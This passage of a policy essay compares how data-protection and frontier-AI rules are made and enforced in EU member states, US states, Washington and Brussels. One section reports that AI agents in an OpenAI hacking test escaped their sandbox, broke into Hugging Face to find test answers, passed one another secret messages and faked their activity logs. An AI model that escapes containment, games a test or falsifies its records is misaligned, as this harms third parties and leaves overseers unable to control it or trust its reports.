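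The results on trackers are also compatible with Frankenreiter's. Removing an advertising company's code from a page changes the page for everyone unless the owner maintains two versions. A right to delete data is easier to limit to users in the EU, because the company can ask where a user lives before acting on a request. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively attribute much of the GDPR's effect on companies abroad to features specific to data protection, so the GDPR may be a poor guide to how AI rules would spread.

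### Facebook changes the contract

Until 2018, every Facebook user outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary. Because the GDPR covers all users of a company based in the EU, it would have protected almost 1.9 billion people, including users in Kenya and Brazil. In April 2018 Facebook announced that it would move 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to its American company, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach*. That left about 400 million under contract with the Irish subsidiary.

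Facebook only had to change which company was named in its terms of service to get a weaker rule, while American battery recyclers had to build plants in Mexico. Users probably noticed nothing, but they could no longer rely on European regulators and courts. TechRadar's *Facebook will move the data of 1.5 billion users* put the potential fine under the new law at about $1.6 billion. Facebook replied that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere, whichever company a user had a contract with.

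Facebook said it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on. Users in the EU did have to opt in, but the feature was on automatically for many Americans, as Frankenreiter recounts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as part of the misconduct behind its $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019. A company's voluntary promise can therefore have legal force outside Europe, but only if a local authority will enforce it, and the company can usually withdraw the promise for the future.

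In May 2018, Microsoft, by contrast, extended the main GDPR rights, including the right to delete data, to its consumer customers worldwide. Microsoft earns much less of its revenue from targeted advertising than Facebook does, so the promise cost it less, and it could advertise its stance on privacy to business customers.

Britain's departure from the EU led companies to move more users. Google announced in early 2020 that it would transfer its British users to its American company, and Facebook followed from 2021, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Facebook’s UK users shift from remit of Dublin HQ* (2020). These users lost less protection than those in Africa or Asia because Britain had kept its own version of the GDPR.

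### One authority leads for the whole EU

Each EU member state has its own data protection authority, so a company that serves all 27 could in theory face 27 investigations. The GDPR avoids this with a "one-stop shop", in which the authority in the country where the company has its main EU base leads any cross-border case. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

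Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their main EU base in Ireland. Ireland, with about 1% of the EU's population, therefore became the lead regulator for most of the largest platforms. It gets jobs and tax revenue from these companies, while nearly all the people whose privacy is at stake live elsewhere. This gives Ireland a reason to be lenient, similar to the one American state bank examiners had.

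The first large cases took years. On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems and his group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept personalized advertising. In a draft decision in October 2021, Ireland's regulator accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed the practice. The European Data Protection Board disagreed, and in January 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million. Meta then switched to a different legal argument instead of asking for consent.

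Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not an EU member, used an emergency procedure in July 2023 to ban the advertising in its own territory for three months. In October the board told Ireland to extend the ban across Europe. Meta began asking for consent that November, five and a half years after the complaint, but people who refused had to pay for a subscription.

Disputed cases offer an unusually direct comparison between levels of government. Ireland's draft shows what a national authority would have done, and the final decision shows what the same authority had to do after the European board had ruled on the same facts under the same law:

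| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late notice of a data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear information for users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal ground for advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers of data to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

These cases exaggerate the typical gap, because a draft reaches the board only when other authorities object. Higher fines also do not prove that the board's decisions gave users more privacy. But all four changes went in the same direction, and the board had overruled Ireland in three-quarters of its EU-wide decisions, according to a 2023 count by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

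Ireland's Data Protection Commission rejects the charge that it is soft on technology companies. It says these cases raise new legal questions and its decisions have to survive appeals by companies with enormous legal budgets. In the Meta transfer case, it had proposed stopping the transfers and considered an additional fine disproportionate. It also says it imposed two-thirds of all fines across Europe in 2022, although the board was responsible for some of that amount.

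Ireland's more recent decisions support its defense better. No other authority objected to its drafts before it fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. Perhaps Ireland became stricter because it expected the board to overrule it otherwise. Any authority would also have needed time to learn how to use the GDPR, which was new in 2018.

The one-stop shop does not apply to cookie consent. An older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for most cookies, and each national authority can enforce it directly. In January 2022, France's authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites made it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. That April, Google began adding a "reject all" button in France, and then across the rest of the EU and in Britain, but it did not promise the button to Americans. A national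 authority changed a global company's conduct across most of Europe in a few months, though the violation was much easier to prove than the one in the advertising case.

The slow cases therefore don't show that national enforcement is always weaker than European enforcement. France could act against a company based in Ireland without waiting for the Irish authority, whereas under the one-stop shop, the authority with perhaps the strongest economic reason for leniency has to act first. Decarolis and Firullo, in *Unlocking growth*, also find that national authorities interpret the GDPR differently and that their incentives lead some to supervise more intensively than others.

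In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. Authorities must share their views earlier and use the same criteria for accepting a complaint. The regulation applies only from April 2027, so it is too early to know whether it works. It leaves the lead role with the country where the company is based, whereas the EU moved direct supervision of its largest banks to the European Central Bank.

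### Did American states follow California?

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in the United States in 2018, and it took effect in 2020. According to *International U.S. data privacy laws and regulations you need to know*, 24 states had such laws by July 2026, and 20 of those laws were in effect. The country still has no equivalent federal law.

Most of these states based their laws on one that Virginia passed in 2021, which business groups preferred to California's. Reuters reported that year that the Virginia bill's sponsor had received the first draft from an Amazon lobbyist. Both states' laws let companies track people who haven't opted out. But in Virginia only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company that fixes a violation within 30 days avoids any penalty. California has a dedicated privacy agency and lets people sue over some data breaches.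 Virginia's law is stricter in at least one respect, because companies need consent to use sensitive data such as health diagnoses, while Californians can only ask companies to limit their use of it.

Two advocacy groups, EPIC and US PIRG, graded the state privacy laws in 2025 and gave California a B+, Virginia an F and no state an A. States with weak laws had no general privacy law before, so this is not a race to the bottom in the usual sense. But once a weak template existed, lobbyists could offer it to other legislatures as a compromise that companies already knew how to follow. Some states later went further. Colorado and Connecticut require companies to honor a browser signal that opts people out automatically, and Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data.

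California's law has had an uncertain effect elsewhere. Many observers expected companies to apply it nationwide, as Microsoft promised to do in 2019. Frankenreiter's results cast doubt on this, though a company may find it harder to separate Californians from Nevadans than Americans from Germans. Yu and colleagues measured a high level of tracking in California, using a test visitor who never opted out. Their result shows that the law does little for people who take no action, who are probably the majority, but it does not show that the law fails.

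California's enforcement has also been modest by European standards. Disney, for instance, agreed to pay $2.75 million for failing to honor opt-outs properly. According to Yu and colleagues, European authorities had imposed €3 billion in fines by March 2026 for just one type of violation, using data without a sufficient legal ground.

A federal law could protect people in the other 26 states, but Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on whether states should be allowed to set stronger rules of their own. A 2022 bill would have required companies to collect only the data they need, but it would also have preempted much of California's law. A House committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, did not bring it to a vote in the full House, citing the protections Californians would lose. California kept its law, and most states still do not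 require companies to limit the data they collect to what they need.

### Europe considers looser rules

The EU is now reconsidering parts of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend several digital laws. The Commission expects it to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

The most disputed change was to the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and sends their records to a company that doesn't have the key. Under the proposal, the records might no longer count as personal data for that company, even though the hospital could still identify every patient. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the official who supervises data protection in EU institutions, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

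National governments agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition. They also supported letting developers use some sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards, and dropping the consent requirement for certain cookies, such as those that measure a website's audience.

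Critics attacked the governments from both sides. Rudl (2026) carried the headline *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), while the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that governments were retreating from simplification. The European Parliament still had to agree on its own position before negotiations could begin. Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* on the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described Parliament's political groups as far apart.

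If the changes pass, they will apply in all 27 member states at once. The GDPR leaves governments some choices, for example on health data, but a country that prefers the old rules could not simply keep them. Countries outside the EU that copied the GDPR would not have to adopt the changes, so some could have stricter laws than the EU's.

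## State and federal rules for frontier AI in the United States

As of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. The rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's will take effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted one. All three rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Several proposals in Congress would add federal duties, and some would also suspend the state laws.

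### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. A year later he signed a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Performing that many operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform a million billion per second.

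Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

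SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, when it applies safeguards, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. Each company decides which capabilities are too dangerous, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it must follow whatever framework it has published. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, though it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to keep them vague.

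When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a nonpublic summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. An incident counts in only four cases:

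- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

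SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or federal authorities. If a report contributes to a company's decision to punish a covered employee, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who discovers a problem outside their own job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

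Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must depend on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this restraint, arguing that it leaves room for experiment and bases rules on demonstrated risks.

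### New York copies its neighbor's law

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher than the final law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. In a memorandum, Hochul wrote that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the whole text with one modeled on California's SB 53. One finding in the New York State Senate's bill repeats a sentence from the California law with a single word changed.

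| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Special whistleblower protection | For staff who handle safety risks | None |
| Compulsory outside audits | None | None |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services |

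The final version of New York's RAISE Act lowered the fines and dropped the audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports a cap of $1 million per violation, the same as California's. California's SB 53 therefore became a model for New York, but following it meant weakening a stricter bill, much as Virginia's privacy law gave other states a weak template.

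Under New York's law, the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, can write detailed rules and will charge large developers to pay for oversight. California's emergency office has much narrower powers to write rules. New York's advantage here could matter more than its shorter deadline, because the state could close a gap without new legislation if the department has the expertise and the governor allows it.

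### Could a developer escape by moving?

SB 53 has no clause limiting it to companies based in California or models trained there, so a developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still meet the law's definition of a frontier developer. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so it covers a Californian company whose model New Yorkers use. To be confident of escaping either law, a developer would have to give up both its offices and its customers in that state. California's chemical warning rules likewise apply to out-of-state companies with customers in California.

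The Constitution limits how far a state can regulate conduct elsewhere, but only loosely when a company sells in the state. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. States' authority is less certain over models that a company never releases. If a developer in Texas used an unreleased model only on its own computers, the model would have no customers in California, and a court might decide that California could not require risk summaries for it. Moving safety staff to another state could also weaken the whistleblower rules.

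The current rules mostly require companies to publish and report information, so companies have little reason to move to another state. A state rule that delayed training for months would cost them far more, so it would test whether the state has the power to impose such a rule and whether companies would stay.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked another company. The test measured how well they could find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that its public products use to block dangerous requests. It put the agents in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

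Instead of solving the tasks, the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave one another secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

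The direct damage was modest. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But Hugging Face had no say in the experiment that put it at risk, nor did the governments of other places where the experiment might have caused harm. Later disclosures showed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May, and California says they gained unauthorized access to a foreign government's health data.

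### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's emergency office told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident, a model that deceives its developer, could apply. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions for this kind of incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, though it was unclear whether they had tried to hide anything. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, since one break-in with limited losses is far less severe than the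 disasters SB 53 describes.

The case for reporting became somewhat stronger after the hearing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is much easier to call deception. It is still debatable whether the attack showed increased catastrophic risk. A reporting duty works badly if the state must settle such questions before it can require a report, because the report is supposed to supply the information needed to answer them.

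This failure had little to do with the level of government. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same words as California, so their laws would not have covered the attack either, nor would a federal law that copied them. California might have learned very little even from a valid report, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

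SB 1047 might have done better. Wiener believes it would have covered the incident, and Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI argues that it would have started the move to compulsory audits. The METR and Redwood investigation shows why compulsory audits could matter. OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have had to accept those terms. It is unclear, however, whether a yearly audit would have caught a flaw in one sandbox.

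### California sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. His office said it was also monitoring whether the wider industry obeyed California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, and neither is SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with rights the community shares. Both laws predate frontier AI by decades and apply to every kind of business.

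Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

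The state is also seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 lost-control incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could make the total much larger. Even so, the order to change its practices probably matters more to OpenAI than the penalties, given the company's size.

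SB 53 may still be relevant. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state accuses OpenAI of violating its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, not following them would violate SB 53 whether or not the break-in was reportable. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over violations of other laws. But Bonta could bring the main claims without any AI statute, so the suit is better evidence for the value of a state's general legal powers than for the value of SB 53.

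### Measured effects so far

No one has yet measured a reduction in harm from the state laws. New York's law is not in force, and California's has been in force for less than a year. Much of the evidence about California's law is confidential, and California's emergency office will publish its first anonymized summary of incidents in 2027 at the earliest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying."

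Published frameworks are easier to observe, but they are hard to attribute to SB 53 because the legislature found that the major developers already published them voluntarily, though not consistently. OpenAI did show restraint in one case, pausing some internal work on its Astra model after deciding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to ignore a threshold in its published framework, but OpenAI also had the publicity from Hugging Face to worry about.

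The state's investigation led OpenAI to acknowledge to Attorney General Bonta more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27. Members of Congress had also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. Comparing the state and federal efforts is not quite fair, because individual members cannot compel a company to answer, while a federal agency or a committee with a subpoena could. Even with subpoenas, Bonta complains that he has received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

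California's politicians moved quickly after the attack. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 9 Newsom signed two laws on AI audits (Xinhua, 2026, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*). One sets criteria for approving independent organizations to verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors by 2029. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

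### Washington tries to override the states

Congress came close to blocking state AI rules before it had written any of its own. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI rules for 10 years. The California Attorney General wrote to congressional leaders several times to oppose the ban, arguing that AI changes too fast for states to give up the power to respond. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

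President Trump then tried to override state laws without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard," as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. It also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. The order could not repeal a state law by itself. In court, the government has to show that a state rule conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, which is hard when Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Companies might have a better argument under the First Amendment, which courts have already used to block some of California's chemical warnings. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a long guide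 to implementing it.

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a broader bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI would face audits twice a year, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer groups opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

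In July a bipartisan group turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House plans from November 2026 would preserve state laws that are stronger than the federal rule. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities.

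The effect of each proposal depends at least as much on what it removes as on what it adds. The table shows the FRONTIER Act's duties twice, because Congress could pass them with or without the June draft's preemption:

| Proposal | Federal duties added | State duties lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban (2025) | None | Most rules specific to AI, for 10 years |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Laws on AI development, for three years |
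| FRONTIER Act duties as a floor | Transparency, incident reports, outside audits | None that are stricter than the federal rule |
| FRONTIER Act duties with the June preemption | Transparency, incident reports, outside audits | Laws on AI development, for three years |

The June draft would probably suspend SB 53's requirements for frameworks and incident reports, since they govern how companies develop models. It is less clear whether it would suspend the whistleblower rules, because California put them in its labor code and a court might not treat them as regulation of AI development. Whether a state could still bring a case like Bonta's under general consumer law would also depend on the draft's wording.

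Audits could easily be worth more than the state duties they replaced, but timing also matters. If Congress suspended the state laws immediately and a federal agency then took 18 months to write its audit rules, developers would face neither set of duties for half of the three years. Homeowners lost state protection in a similar way when a federal agency overrode state mortgage laws before Congress had written an adequate replacement. Congress could avoid the gap by suspending each state duty only once a federal equivalent was in force.

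### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much stricter federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

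Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the escaped agents before Hugging Face did, and they would not have needed OpenAI's permission to ask what went wrong. The power to block training goes far beyond SB 53. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning powerful companies would shape the rules in their own favor. Amodei's company would face the same duties, but it could probably afford them more easily than a smaller rival.

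Unlike a duty to publish a framework, the waiting period would work much better as a national rule than as a state one. If only California imposed it, a developer could move its internal research to another state and still sell the finished model to Californians. Under a federal rule, a developer could not avoid the waiting period by moving the research to another state, but it could still move it abroad.

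### Who is better placed to regulate?

The federal government has a clear advantage when national security is involved. To test whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, examiners need to know which details are secret, and state officials rarely have access to them. Arnold and Llerena add that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to act on national security. They also criticize state laws that limit how information about internal models can be shared. SB 53 lets California pass incident and whistleblower reports to federal officials, but it doesn't list summaries of risk from internal use among the documents the state can share. Those summaries may be the most useful to national security agencies, because a company's strongest models are often ones it has not released.

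A federal testing agency could work alongside SB 53, and California could amend the law to share more information, without Congress suspending state laws. SB 53 already allows California's emergency services office to accept a federal incident-reporting system that is at least as strict as the state's. A company could then choose to follow the federal system instead, and would violate state law if it failed to do so.

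States have acted faster than Congress, but not always more strictly. California has passed one frontier law and two audit laws since the 2024 veto, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. Supporters also see the states as places to experiment. *Trust but Verify* argues that California's experience can give federal lawmakers real-world evidence. With three laws this similar, however, the country is running close to a single experiment, and one badly drafted definition leaves the same gap in all of them. New York's power to write rules may soon provide a better comparison.

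California also has mixed motives, like Ireland in data protection, because the companies it regulates bring it jobs and tax revenue. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his stated objection was that it applied strict standards to large models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. Concern for a local industry may also have contributed. But national office does not make politicians stricter when the industry is in their own state. Eight of California's members of Congress had urged the veto, dismissing the risks the bill addressed as hypothetical. One of them, Ro Khanna, still does not regret opposing it and wants a federal regulator instead.

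### What do different state laws cost?

Critics of state rules usually say that 50 versions would be expensive to follow. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's audit laws partly because they could add to regulatory fragmentation. No one seems to have measured what the differences between the frontier laws cost developers. The best-known estimate for a related field comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. In 2022 it projected that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over 10 years. That forecast involved far more businesses and laws than frontier AI regulation does.

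The differences between state rules probably place little burden on frontier AI developers at present. The strictest duties apply to a handful of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the three states share a definition of an incident. A developer can meet both California's ordinary deadline and New York's by reporting within 72 hours. OpenAI asked Congress for national requirements but also supported California's audit laws, which it would be unlikely to do if state rules were already a serious burden.

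Developers' costs could rise quickly if states required different safety tests, or if one state required a safeguard that another prohibited. A national rule would then save them substantial money. It could set common testing methods and reporting forms while still letting states require more information or impose higher penalties, since those differences do not require a company to build a second model.

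## EU rules for frontier AI models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to test their most powerful models and reduce the risks they find, while California's SB 53 mainly requires them to publish and follow their own safety plans. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for these models. National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules, such as those on software that screens job applicants. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) calls this a hybrid model.

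### Which models the Act covers

The AI Office treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk." The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* amounts to a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, could spread widely, and would significantly affect the EU market because of the model's reach or its harm to health, safety, rights or society.

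The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The 10,000 chips that would take about four months to reach California's threshold would pass the EU's in less than 12 days. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model should not be classified as a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so a startup with a large enough model has the same basic duties as Google.

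### From broad duties to a detailed code

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model's weights under a free license are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

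RGPD's *Article 55* sets out four additional duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

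The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. A group of independent experts filled in many of these details in a voluntary code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in another way.

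The code's safety chapter covers at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. A company decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept. It then tests the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and reports the results to the AI Office when it releases the model. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. As in California, the company sets its own limits, but the AI Office sees the evidence behind them and can challenge it.

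By September 2026 the code had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation," according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not signatories.

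Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that signed the code of practice could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. That would be reasonable if the companies follow the code, but lighter scrutiny also makes it harder to find out whether they do.

### One supervisor for 27 countries

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. *Article 92* also lets it request access to the model, including its source code. In 2026 the Commission adopted detailed procedures for these evaluations and for imposing fines.

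If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it. It can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The AI Office may first try to settle the matter in a "structured dialogue" with the company. These measures are formally requests, but a company that ignores one risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the limit:

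maximum fine = the larger of (3% × worldwide annual revenue) and €15 million

A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million under EU rules, while the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

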